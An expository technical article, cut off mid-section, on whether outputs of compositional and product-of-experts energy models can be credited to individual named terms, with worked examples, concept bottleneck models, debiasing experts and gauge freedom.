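# Crediting outputs to individual terms in compositional and product-of-experts energy models

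## Energy models built as sums of named terms

An energy-based model is a statistical model that assigns a number, called the energy, to every output it could produce, such as every image of a certain size or every way of filling in a puzzle grid. Outputs with lower energy are more probable. In many such models, the energy is a sum of separate, named terms. A face generator may add an energy for "smiling" to an energy for "black hair", and a puzzle solver may add up one energy per rule.

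In an energy model built as a sum of named terms, we can read off how much each term adds to an output's energy. Whether we can also tell how much of the output, such as a generated face, came from each term depends on how the model turns energies into outputs. Knowing this would help someone find the term behind a bad output or show that a certain rule mattered to a solution.

### From an energy to an output

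The model converts energies into probabilities with an exponential:

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}e^{-E(x')}$$

Here $x$ is one output and the sum runs over all outputs (for continuous outputs it becomes an integral). The constant $Z$, called the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, if there are only three outputs, with energies 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so $Z$ is about 1.50 and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 10 to all three energies would change $Z$ but not the probabilities. Minus the logarithm of $Z$ is the free energy $F$, a term from physics (with temperature set to one), so $-\log p(x)=E(x)-F$.

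For images nobody can compute $Z$, because the sum has far too many entries. Two things survive without it. The ratio of two outputs' probabilities is $e^{E(y)-E(x)}$, in which $Z$ cancels, and the slope of the energy does not involve $Z$ either. Samplers exploit the slope. The usual one, Langevin sampling, starts from random noise and repeats the step

$$x_k=x_{k-1}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\nabla E(x_{k-1})+\omega_k,$$

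where $\lambda$ is a step size and $\omega_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance $\lambda$. Each step goes a little downhill in energy and then gets a random kick.

*Energy Generative Modeling* (Wang, Xue and Dixon, 2026) proves that without the random kick, the sampler does not keep the model's distribution even when it starts there. On a toy target with eight clusters, the noiseless runs resembled the target best at about step 50, then piled up on eight points. The runs with noise reached the right distribution by about step 100 and stayed there.

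### Multiplying experts adds energies

*Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999) gave an earlier description of the sum of terms, as a product of probabilities. It proposed combining several probability models of the same data by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result. Each model, or expert, can then cover one constraint. For example, one expert might assign low probability to sentences whose tenses disagree, and another to sentences whose subject and verb disagree in number. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a low value from either expert lowers the product.

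Write each expert as $p_i(x)=e^{-E_i(x)}/Z_i$, give it a weight $w_i$, and multiply:

$$p(x)\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}\;\propto\;e^{-\sum_i w_iE_i(x)}$$

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding energies. *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (Wang, Anand and colleagues, 2026) gives the short proof and explains what happens to the separate normalisers. Each $Z_i$ is a constant, so the final rescaling absorbs it, leaving one joint $Z$ that has to be computed from the summed energy.

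A two-term example on a line, small enough to work by hand, shows all of this:

$$E_A(x)=\frac{x^2}{2},\qquad E_B(x)=\frac{3(x-4)^2}{2}$$

On its own, term A gives a bell curve centred at 0 with standard deviation 1. Term B gives one centred at 4 with standard deviation 0.58. Their sum is

$$E_A(x)+E_B(x)=2(x-3)^2+6,$$

which is lowest at $x=3$ and gives a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5, narrower than either of the originals. At 3 the slope of A is $+3$ and the slope of B is $-3$, so they cancel. Term B is three times as stiff as A, which is why the compromise sits three quarters of the way towards 4. The normalisers are about 2.51 for A and 1.45 for B, while the joint one is about 0.0031, over a thousand times smaller than their product. No value of $x$ has low energy under both terms, and the joint $Z$ registers that clash. Neither $Z_A$ nor $Z_B$ contains any trace of it.

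### Why a mixture assigns credit and a product does not

The more familiar way to combine models is a mixture, which averages the probabilities: $p(x)=\sum_k\pi_k\,p_k(x)$, with weights $\pi_k$ that sum to one. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, describes a mixture as a two-stage process that first picks one component and then lets that component generate the output. Since exactly one component made each output, it is sensible to ask which, and Bayes' rule answers:

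$$r_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_l\pi_l\,p_l(x)}$$

Statisticians call $r_k(x)$ the responsibility of component $k$. The responsibilities sum to one by construction. *Mixed Effects Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses this formula to measure each expert's responsibility for an observation. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) stresses that responsibilities follow from the mixture's own likelihood, unlike heuristic scores of an expert's confidence.

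In an equal mixture of the bell curves of A and B, the density of A at $x=3$ is 0.0044 and that of B is 0.154, so B has a responsibility of 97% and A has 3%. These percentages describe which component the draws came from. About 97 in 100 of the mixture's draws that land very near 3 came from B.

Multiplying the same two curves removes the picking stage, so there is no longer a hidden choice for a responsibility to estimate. Hinton's 2002 paper describes a procedure that replaces it, at least for discrete outputs, in which every expert draws an output independently and all of them draw again until every draw matches. This would be far too slow in practice, but it shows that any accepted output came from both A and B. If "responsible" means "generated it", both terms are responsible for the whole output, and there are no shares to report. A formula could still assign percentages, but the product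 model does not supply one, so anyone who proposes one has to justify it on other grounds.

In a product of experts, many experts have their own hidden variables, such as a switch for whether a certain edge is present in an image patch. Given the output, the hidden variables of different experts are independent, so each expert's can be inferred separately. Hinton likens this to reading off coefficients on orthogonal axes. The inference describes an expert's internal state but does not measure how much that expert contributed to producing the output.

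Mixtures provide responsibilities, but they fail for data in which several causes act at once. Hinton and Teh (2001) explain why in *Discovering Multiple Constraints that are Frequently Approximately Satisfied*. If images can contain several objects, an accurate mixture needs a separate component for every combination of objects. With ten objects, each present or absent, a mixture needs 1,024 components, while a product might need only ten experts. Responsibilities are therefore clearest when each output has a single source, but people build models out of named terms mostly because their outputs have several sources.

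### And, or, not

Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, treated these combinations as logic and used them to generate images from separately trained concepts. For two concepts with energies $E_1$ and $E_2$ the formulas are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{1 and 2:}\quad & E=E_1+E_2\\
\text{1 or 2:}\quad & E=-\log\left(e^{-E_1}+e^{-E_2}\right)\\
\text{2 and not 1:}\quad & E=E_2-\alpha E_1
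\end{aligned}$$

Only the conjunction is a plain sum. The disjunction is a mixture, and *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise pairs mixtures with OR and products with AND. The formula as written assumes that both concepts have the same normaliser; otherwise each exponential must be divided by its own $Z$. Because the disjunction is a mixture, each concept has a responsibility for a given image, which is the probability that the image came from that concept. The sampler's downhill direction is the average of the two terms' slopes, weighted by these responsibilities. A user can therefore find out which concept an image probably came from after asking for "red or blue", but not after asking for "red and round".

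The negation subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the unwanted concept's energy. It needs a second concept to hold on to, because a subtracted energy alone usually gives no valid distribution, and Du, Li and Mordatch report that sampling from one produces chaotic textures. The fraction is a matter of tuning. They used 0.01, Wang, Xue and Dixon used 0.35 on a toy problem, and *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the exponent needs an exhaustive search. Any credit given to a negated term inherits that choice. (Anyone coding these up should derive the sampling step from the energies above: the update rules printed in the 2020 paper for disjunction and negation have the sign reversed.)

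Wang, Xue and Dixon compared all three formulas in a small experiment. They trained one energy on four clusters at the corners of a square, $(\pm3,\pm3)$, and another on four clusters along the axes, at distance 4 from the centre. They then combined the two using each formula, without retraining, and drew 5,000 samples per formula.

- The negation worked almost perfectly. It put 4,973 samples within 1.5 of a wanted centre and none within 1.5 of an unwanted one.
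- The disjunction covered both sets of clusters, with a tilt towards one set. The paper blames a mismatch of 0.023 between the normalisers. If that figure is in energy units it changes the odds by only about 2%, so it may not be the whole explanation.
- The conjunction put its samples on a ring between the clusters. No point in the plane is a favourite of both energies, so the sampler found the lowest points of the sum, which are favourites of neither.

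The ring is the two-dimensional version of $x=3$. The setting is artificial, but the mechanism requires only two terms whose energies are lowest in different places.

### Diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which ordinarily predict noise rather than output an energy. Such a model receives an image $x$ with noise of size $\sigma_t$ mixed in and predicts that noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x,t)$. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains that this prediction gives an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy images, through $\nabla_x\log q_t(x)\approx-\epsilon_\theta(x,t)/\sigma_t$. Since log-probability is minus energy plus a constant, the score is minus the gradient of an energy, with one energy for each noise level. Scores can be added and subtracted like energies, which is enough to write down conjunctions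 and negations. They are not enough for disjunctions, because the responsibilities in the "or" formula depend on the energies' values, which the gradients at an image do not determine. Attribution is limited in the same way, since an ordinary diffusion model gives the gradient of each term at an image but not the term's energy. Getting that energy requires training the network to output one, as the paper also proposes.

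### What makes per-term credit tempting, and what stands in its way

Hinton and Teh give the best argument for crediting outputs to individual terms. They define an expert as a way of attaching an energy $E_j(x)$ to any possible input $x$, and observe that once an expert's parameters are fixed, its energy for an input does not depend on the other experts. In their models, each expert's energy is a penalty for how badly the input violates one constraint, so that penalty is the same whether the model contains ten constraints or a thousand.

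In a sum of energies, an auditor can evaluate one term on its own for any image and get exactly the number it contributes inside the full model. These contributions add up to the total energy. Many models lack this property. In a multilayer neural network, for example, what one unit computes usually depends on many others.

A term is independent of the others once its parameters are fixed. When experts are trained together, though, the training gradient for each one contains an average over outputs of the whole product, so the other experts influence what it learns.

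Even for finished terms, the breakdown by term explains only the score of a given output. It doesn't explain which outputs the model produces, because the sampler follows the gradient of the summed energy and the joint $Z$ is computed over every possible output with all the terms included. In the two-term example, 68% of the combined model's outputs fall between 2.5 and 3.5, compared with 19% for term B alone and 0.6% for term A alone. The energy functions $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the same in all three cases, and neither alone would lead anyone to expect an output near 3.

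In a 2002 paper, Hinton fitted a product of 15 simple experts to points that lay in tight clusters on a grid, with one grid position left empty. In the fitted model, two experts' long, thin bell curves crossed at each cluster. Two of the curves also crossed at the empty position, so the model generated points there too, even though training had positioned each curve to fit other clusters. The new points came from the crossing, which has no entry of its own in a list of the experts' separate energies.

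## Checking that a term measures what its name says

Suppose an auditor reports that the "smiling" term lowered a face's energy by 4. The figure may be exact, but it is about smiling only if the term responds to smiles. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that, so it needs separate evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on how the term was obtained.

### Experts that learn together

Names are least secure when several experts learn at once from unlabelled data. Hinton derives the training rule for this case. To make a training example $x$ more probable, the rule changes the parameters $\theta_i$ of expert $i$ in the direction

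$$\frac{\partial\log p(x)}{\partial\theta_i}=-\frac{\partial E_i(x)}{\partial\theta_i}+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\!\left[\frac{\partial E_i(x')}{\partial\theta_i}\right]$$

The first part lowers the expert's energy at the real example, and the second raises it at outputs $x'$ of the whole product. Expert $i$ stops changing once the two cancel on average over the data, when the product's outputs match the data in the respects that expert $i$ can influence. The rule never compares the data with what expert $i$ would generate alone.

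The two-term example on a line shows the consequence. Let the centres of the two terms be adjustable, so that $E_A=(x-a)^2/2$ and $E_B=3(x-b)^2/2$, and suppose that the training data average 3. Averaged over the data, the training direction for $a$ is

$$3-\frac{a+3b}{4},$$

the data's mean minus the product's mean. Training therefore stops at $a=0$, $b=4$, the values used earlier, but it stops just as well at $a=6$, $b=2$. Both pairs give exactly the same combined model. Someone who named term A "pulls towards low values" after the first run would have to give it the opposite name after the second. (This is a case of gauge freedom, which the next section takes up.)

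Hinton notes that a product can fit the data well even if every expert puts much of its probability on wrong outputs, as long as different experts do so in different places. In one experiment he fitted 40 experts to 500 small images, each containing a single edge. About half of the experts were active for any given image, and together they reconstructed it very well. Some of them looked like edge detectors. Others were used for two sets of edges, with opposite contrast and in different positions, which makes them hard to name both briefly and accurately. In his experiment with clusters on a grid, five of the 15 experts had nothing left to correct and stayed vague.

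Hinton's simulations are evidence against training each expert separately first as a remedy. Products that started from separately specialised experts were far more likely to get stuck in a poor solution than products that started from vague, random ones.

Goessling and Amit (2017) observe in *Dynamic Partition Models* that products also tend to spread responsibility for each part of an output over many experts. In the models they discuss, every active expert contributes to every pixel, and the contributions add up. When the contributions agree, the product is more certain than any single expert, so training can favour using several. A common way to encourage specialisation is to penalise the sum of the contributions' absolute sizes, but this doesn't help here because the penalty is the same whether one expert contributes 4 or four experts contribute 1 each.

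They tested this on ten on-off variables in five pairs, with exactly one variable on in each pair. Their own method lets the most reliable active expert determine each variable, and after 15 rounds each of its ten experts covered exactly one pair. A restricted Boltzmann machine, which is a product with one expert per hidden on-off unit, still had muddled experts after 1,000 rounds. They compared the experts by eye, on data that suit their method, so the result shows that products tend to learn muddled experts, not that they always do.

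### Energies discovered in images

Du, Li and colleagues introduced COMET in 2021, in *Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts*, to find nameable terms without labels. An encoder network turns an image $x$ into several codes $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and a single energy network turns each code into an energy function $E(\cdot,z_k)$ over images. COMET then starts from random noise and tries to rebuild the image by gradient descent on the sum of these energies, as in Langevin sampling but without the noise added at each step.

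Training minimises the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the original, summed over the steps. The energies have no probabilistic interpretation. The loss depends only on the image their sum produces, so it doesn't require any single energy to represent one thing.

Du and colleagues chose a name for each energy once it had been learned. They plotted the energy's gradient over the pixels, looked at where it was strong, and posited a factor by "qualitative inspection". For rendered rooms, they chose camera position, lighting direction, floor position and lighting intensity. An energy with sharp gradients along shadows, for example, became "lighting direction". For faces, they chose hair, background lighting, facial expression and skin colour. The hair energy is called "hair style" in one figure and "hair color" in the text, which suggests that such names are imprecise.

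Swapping energies between images gives better evidence of what each one measures than looking at them does. If the energy named "facial expression" comes from one photo and all the others from a second, the rebuilt face should show the first photo's expression and otherwise resemble the second. Du and colleagues report that such swaps worked reliably on faces. In room scenes, however, they had to vary the "floor position" energy as well as the "camera position" energy to move the camera. The dataset has no separate factor for the floor, so the "floor position" energy probably captures part of the camera's effect. They also acknowledge that lighting and objects did not separate completely in another dataset, where one recombined scene had the wrong lighting in its centre.

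The paper also reports the Mutual Information Gap, which is high when one coordinate of a model's internal code holds much more information about a factor than any other coordinate does. COMET scored 19.6 out of 100 on the rooms, against 10.9 for β-VAE, a standard method for finding separate factors, but 19.6 is still far from one coordinate per factor. Du and colleagues computed the score after pooling all of the codes and extracting their main directions of variation, so the score is little evidence of whether the energy called "lighting intensity" measures lighting intensity.

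What a discovered term represents also depends on design choices. On scenes of simple solid objects, the default version of COMET separated objects, floor and lighting. With a recurrent encoder, smaller codes and added information about pixel positions, the energies corresponded to individual objects instead. Agreement with the true object outlines rose from 0.41 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

### Concept energies trained against labels

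Human labels give a name much firmer support. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts concepts with human names, such as "yellow breast", and then predicts the class from those concepts. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such a classifier (ECBM for short) out of energies:

- The class energy $E_{\text{class}}(x,y)$ is low when image $x$ fits class $y$.
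- The concept energy is a sum of terms $E_k(x,c_k)$, one per concept, each low when the value $c_k$ (present or absent) fits the image.
- The global energy $E_{\text{global}}(c,y)$ is low when the concepts fit each other and the class.

Each concept term has its own normaliser, which is a sum over only two values:

$$p(c_k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E_k(x,c_k)}}{e^{-E_k(x,0)}+e^{-E_k(x,1)}}$$

Training pushes this probability towards the human annotation for concept $k$. No other term can fit that annotation in its place, as another expert could in a jointly trained product. However, all the terms that take the image as input share one image encoder.

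ECBM predicts by searching for the concepts and class with the lowest joint energy, $E=E_{\text{class}}+\lambda_c\sum_kE_k+\lambda_gE_{\text{global}}$. The joint energy also gives conditional probabilities. If a user fixes some concepts, the probability of any combination of the remaining concepts and the class is $e^{-E}$ for that combination, divided by the sum of $e^{-E}$ over all such combinations.

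Suppose, as an invented example, that a bird's class is known and both weights are 1. The "yellow belly" term has energy 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", so the image alone gives a yellow belly a probability of 27%. A user then confirms that the breast is yellow, which makes the global energy 0 if the belly is also yellow and 3 if it isn't. The total energy is now 1 for "present" and 3 for "absent", and the probability of a yellow belly rises to 88%. The global term caused this increase, so crediting the final 88% to the "yellow belly" term would be a mistake.

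Xu and colleagues also compute how likely a concept is given a class, by combining the global and concept energies and averaging over images. For 20 concepts of one warbler species, these estimates differed from the true frequencies by less than 0.01 on average. (The formulas printed in the main text leave out an exponential in one denominator; the appendix has it.)

On a standard set of bird photos, ECBM got all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of images, compared with 39.6% for the best competing model. It named the species correctly for 81.2%, but the concept terms may not deserve credit for this, because the class energy alone, which doesn't take concepts as input, reached 82.5%. The model without the class energy reached 72.6%. On celebrity faces, combining the terms did improve accuracy. The full model scored 34.3%, compared with 26.5% for the class energy alone and 17.5% for the model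 without it.

Correcting a concept by hand tests whether the class prediction depends on it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, corrections spread to related concepts better in ECBM than in competing models, but they improved class accuracy less than in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on images of invented robots, whose type depends on a known rule over seven body parts. When every correction was right, accuracy changed as follows.

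| Model | No correction | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |

Correcting concepts to their true values at first made ECBM's predictions worse. ECBM predicts the robot's type from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts after that. To separate the effect of this switch from the effect of the corrections, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" concepts with the model's own answers. ECBM's accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.2 percentage points, although no concept value changed. With true values it fell by only 1.6 points, so the correct information made up for most of the loss from the switch. In this set-up, it would have been wrong to credit ECBM's original prediction to its concept terms, because the model made that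 prediction from the image.

The terms also affected each other through the shared encoder. When the list of concepts omitted some foot shapes that appeared in the test images, retraining ECBM without its concept losses made it about 8 points more accurate. The benchmark used small images and a small encoder, so these figures may not hold for bird photos.

### When a concept score carries more than its concept

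A term can predict its own label accurately and still carry other information. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In inter-concept leakage, the representation of one concept contains more information about another concept than the true labels would. In task leakage, the representation contains more information about the final class $Y$ than the true concept does. This means $I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information and $\hat C_i$ is the predicted version of concept $C_i$. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage more broadly, as any information from outside the list of concepts.

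*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model predicts "male" correctly because the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. Crediting the prediction to "young" would mislead readers about what the score measures, and checking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

A low leakage score is good evidence that a concept measures what its name says only if the model uses that concept to make its prediction. On the robots, ECBM scored 0.0017 for task leakage and zero for leakage between concepts, the lowest of four designs. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to predict the class from the image. Its concept scores therefore didn't have to carry extra information.

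### Experts that learn the remainder

Jointly trained experts correct only the errors the others leave. Product-of-experts debiasing in language models uses this. The usual task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In the training data, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise usually does follow, so models learn to count shared words. This shortcut fails on HANS, a test set built to catch it. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", even though the two sentences contain the same words.

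In the basic version, researchers first train a weak "bias-only" expert that can pick up little except the shortcut. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) it is a simple linear classifier whose inputs describe word overlap, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. They then freeze it and train the main model inside a product,

$$p(y\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p_{\text{bias}}+\log p_{\text{main}}\big),$$

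and discard the bias expert before testing.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the main model assigns them equal probability. If the bias expert assigns the right answer a probability of 95%, the product does too, and the training signal for the main model has size 0.05. If the bias expert assigns it 5%, the signal has size 0.95, which is 19 times as strong. The main model therefore learns mostly from the examples that the bias expert gets wrong, as *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) also explains.

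The scheme relies on the bias expert capturing the bias it is named for. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) compared several bias experts. One built by hand to follow word overlap recognised none of the non-implications in HANS, as expected of an expert that uses only overlap, and it gave the best debiasing. An expert given only the hypothesis could not capture overlap, and debiasing with it helped less. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) used a weak model without specifying which bias it should learn. The model could be called a word-overlap expert only after testing on HANS showed that it relied heavily on overlap.

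It is harder to establish whether the main model ends up as the unbiased remainder. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) fine-tuned the language model BERT with and without debiasing, five times each. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from BERT's internal representation whether every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. Their main measure was compression, or how many times shorter a description of the correct answers becomes when using the probe. A value of 1 means the representation doesn't help.

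| Model | Accuracy on HANS pairs where the shortcut fails | Compression of the overlap information |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | – | 1.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.9% | 3.2 |
| Product-of-experts debiasing | 65.3% | 4.0 |

The split held at least partly in behaviour, since the debiased model used the shortcut much less often. It did not hold inside the model, where information about word overlap became easier to extract. In this version, the bias expert kept learning alongside the main model. A variant with a small, frozen bias expert reached 3.6, still above ordinary fine-tuning. A plausible explanation is that the main model has to detect overlap to counteract the bias expert where overlap misleads. "Unbiased" therefore reasonably describes the main model's answers, but the model still contains information about overlap.

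*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) applies the same product to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and often favour long ones. An expert with 7 billion parameters is meant to learn what people want, while one with 560 million parameters and a learning rate about three times as high is meant to learn the preference for length. The smaller size and higher learning rate do not guarantee that the second expert measures length, so this needs testing, for example on long and short answers of equal quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains its small model to capture length bias more directly, by fitting it to the relation between length and reward.

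### Checks to run before crediting a term

One check is to run the sampler on $E_i$ without the other terms and have people, or a classifier trained on other data, count how many outputs show the named attribute. A "smiling" term that produces smiles has passed a demanding test. Failure is harder to interpret for a jointly trained expert, which may be useful in the product but generate nonsense by itself. In that case, its name is accurate only when it is combined with the other experts. COMET's energies don't define probabilities, so the equivalent check is to minimise one energy and look at the result. ECBM's concept terms score "present" or "absent" for a given image and can't generate one, so only the checks below apply to them.

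**Scoring held-out labelled data.** One test for a smiling term is to compute $E_i$ for smiling and unsmiling faces, then count how often the smiling face has the lower energy across all pairs of one smiling and one unsmiling face. A useless term gets about 50%. The count depends only on the order of the energies, so adding a constant to the term or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the result, and the terms don't need to be on a common scale. (Similar results for image models appear later, with the tests for interference.) The data should include cases that were rare in training, where a shortcut and the real attribute would give different answers. The HANS dataset does this for word overlap in natural language inference.

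**Vary what the term is not named for.** The check on held-out data can still flatter a term if attributes occur together. Suppose that a "smiling" term has these average energies:

| | Black hair | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 1 | 2 |
| Not smiling | 3 | 4 |

A smile lowers the smile term's energy by 2 at either hair colour. Black hair also lowers it by 1, whether or not the person smiles, so the term responds to hair half as strongly as to its own attribute. If 90% of the smiling faces in the test set have black hair and 90% of the others are blond, the average energy is 1.1 for smiling faces and 3.9 for the others. The term then appears to respond to smiles by 2.8, but 0.8 of that is a response to hair. Comparing faces within one hair colour removes the error. In a combined model, it makes sense to check first for responses to the attributes that the other terms are named for,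 because those responses are the most likely to misplace credit.

**A term's scores can contain information that its label cannot explain.** *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes a test for this in models that predict a class from concepts. The test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. One simple classifier learns to predict the class from the true labels of the first few concepts, and another learns to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the scores contain information about the class that the true labels do not.

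**One test replaces a term's output with its own rounded answer.** It exposed ECBM's switch between routes, and it also detects leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues applied it to the robots by rounding concept scores to yes or no. An ordinary concept bottleneck with accurate concept labels lost nothing from the rounding, and it gained 25.4 points on the affected robots when they supplied the true values. With concepts that a language model had written, the bottleneck lost 7.8 points from rounding and exactly as much from the true values. The classifier had been relying on fine gradations in the scores, and whether the named concept was present made no difference to the loss. They found a similar failure in a single run on photographs of 25 bird species. When human annotators had labelled the concepts for training, correcting all the concepts raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%. When CLIP, a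 model that matches images to text, had supplied the labels, the same corrections lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%.

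## Putting terms on a common scale

Two terms can each measure the attribute they are named for and still have energies that aren't comparable. Suppose the "smiling" term gives a face an energy of 4 and the "black hair" term gives it 40. This doesn't mean that hair counted ten times as much as the smile, because the numbers depend on where each term's zero is and on the chosen weights. If both terms came from one training run, the numbers also depend on how that run happened to divide the energy between them.

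### Offsets

Adding a constant to one term of a conjunction shifts every output's total energy by the same amount, so it changes the term's reported contribution without changing any probabilities. In the two-term example on a line, the output $x=3$ has energy 4.5 under A and 1.5 under B, so A seems to supply 75% of the total. If we add 10 to B, A's share drops to 28%. If we instead subtract 6 from B, the total is zero and A's share is undefined.

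The constant cancels out of the training rule, so training doesn't determine it. Something incidental, such as a penalty that keeps energies small, usually does.

In a disjunction the constant does matter, because raising $E_1$ by $c$ multiplies concept 1's part of the "or" formula by $e^{-c}$. Without a correction, the combined model draws concept 1 with a share of

$$\frac{Z_1}{Z_1+Z_2}.$$

This is why Du and colleagues had to assume equal normalisers. They say unequal normalisers would only skew the shares, which they don't regard as a dramatic failure, but how serious the skew is depends on the size of the mismatch. If $\log Z_1$ exceeds $\log Z_2$ by 1, the shares are 73% and 27%. If it exceeds it by 5, they are 99.3% and 0.7%, and a user who asked for "red or blue" gets almost only red.

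Their evidence for the assumption is that three of their models gave similar energies, between −0.01 and 0.01, to the images they were trained on. This is weak support. Two images whose energies differ by 0.02 differ in probability by only 2%, so a model with energies in that range everywhere would make faces barely more probable than noise. Images outside the training set must have quite different energies (or the sampler must run at a much lower temperature than the formula implies), and the normaliser sums over those images too.

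Counting outputs is a better test, and Du and colleagues did that too. They asked for an object at position 1 or position 2 and generated 1,000 images, of which 43.2% had it at position 1 and 41.3% at position 2. When used alone, the energy for position 1 put the object in the right place 87.5% of the time, and the energy for position 2 did so 81.7% of the time. An even mixture of the two would therefore have given 43.8% and 40.9%, very close to the observed rates. However, both energies appear to come from one network that takes the position as an input, so their normalisers are more likely to be similar than those of separately trained "smiling" and "black hair" networks.

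### Weights

Doubling a term's energy and halving its weight leaves the model unchanged, so an auditor should at least report the weighted energy $w_iE_i$ rather than $E_i$. The weight is often set by hand to a value chosen because it worked.

Raising a term's weight can lower its contribution. In the example on a line, doubling B's weight moves the lowest point of the total from 3 to 3.43. B's contribution at the lowest point falls from 1.5 to 0.98, while A's rises from 4.5 to 5.88.

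Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Energy-Guided Recursive Model*, provide a case where hand-set weights are easy to see. A recursive model solves a puzzle by passing its draft answer through the same small network many times. Zhao and Tang generate 128 candidate answers per puzzle with such a network and pick the candidate with the lowest energy. Their method (ERM for short) needs no further training, because they write most of the energy down from the rules:

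$$E(y)=\mu\,G(y)-\sum_j\tau\log\sum_{m\in\mathcal M_j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta\,d_j(y,m)}{\tau}\right)$$

Each $j$ is a small part of the puzzle, such as a numbered clue and the cells around it. The set $\mathcal M_j$ lists the legal ways to fill in that part, which Zhao and Tang call memories, and $d_j(y,m)$ measures how far the candidate $y$ is from legal pattern $m$. When $\tau$ is close to zero, each local term is $\beta$ times the distance to the nearest legal pattern. The global penalty $G$ covers rules that can't be checked within any one part, such as the rule that a path must be connected.

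For a set of five types of pencil puzzle, the global weight $\mu$ is 64 and the distance scale $\beta$ is 128. For mazes, the global penalty has weight 1, and the local terms have a distance scale of 1 and an extra weight of 0.25. Suppose a hypothetical candidate is 0.1 away from the nearest legal pattern in one place and has a global penalty of 0.2. With the pencil-puzzle weights, the local and global terms contribute 12.8 each. With the maze weights, the local term contributes 0.025 and the global term contributes 0.2, so the global term looks eight times as important for the same two faults.

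ERM selects answers very well. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved when every method chooses from the same 128 candidates. "Learned score" is the network's estimate of whether it has finished, and "best possible" counts every puzzle with at least one correct candidate.

| Puzzle | Single attempt | Majority vote | Learned score | Network's confidence | ERM | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
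| Sudoku | 89.31 | 97.90 | 98.54 | 98.58 | 98.83 | 98.83 |
| Pencil puzzles | 68.44 | 79.07 | 83.39 | 80.73 | 88.04 | 88.04 |
| Mazes | 89.10 | 97.80 | 97.30 | 97.80 | 99.30 | 99.30 |

These results don't support any particular choice of weights, though. A correct solution breaks no rule, so for pencil puzzles and mazes its energy is about zero when $\tau$ is small, whatever the weights are. Every candidate that breaks a rule has a higher energy as long as the weights are positive. The weights therefore hardly affect which candidate has the lowest energy, but they determine how a wrong candidate's energy divides among the terms. Zhao and Tang acknowledge that their comparisons don't separate the effect of the local terms from that of the global penalty, or from that of a program that just checks the rules.

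The Sudoku energy is a different mixture again. It has no global penalty, and its distances use the network's own probabilities for each digit, so a low energy partly reflects the network's confidence. (Other systems learn the costs of Sudoku's rules from examples, as the next section describes.)

In the maze energy, the local terms and the global penalty both depend on how many neighbouring path cells each path cell has, so a dead end raises both. Zhao and Tang could have penalised dead ends in only one of them, by a correspondingly larger amount, without changing any candidate's total energy. A dead end would then count entirely as a local fault or entirely as a global one.

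### Gauge freedom

In physics, gauge freedom means that a model's parameters can change without changing any of its predictions. Adding an offset is the simplest case. More generally, we can add any function $g(x)$ to one term and subtract it from another.

In the previous section's example, training the two terms on a line could end with their centres at 0 and 4, or at 6 and −2. The only difference is that $6x-18$ has moved from A to B. At the output 4, A supplies 8 and B supplies 0 in the first version, while A supplies 2 and B supplies 6 in the second.

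This undermines a per-term reading less when the terms were trained separately. If "smiling" and "black hair" are each trained on their own data, moving a function from one term to the other would leave neither fitting its data. Separate training therefore fixes everything about a term except its offset. Terms trained together on one dataset have no comparable constraint.

Potts models make the freedom easy to write down. A Potts model describes several variables, each with a limited number of values, and its energy contains a table for each variable and a table for each pair:

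$$E(a)=\sum_i h_i(a_i)+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$$

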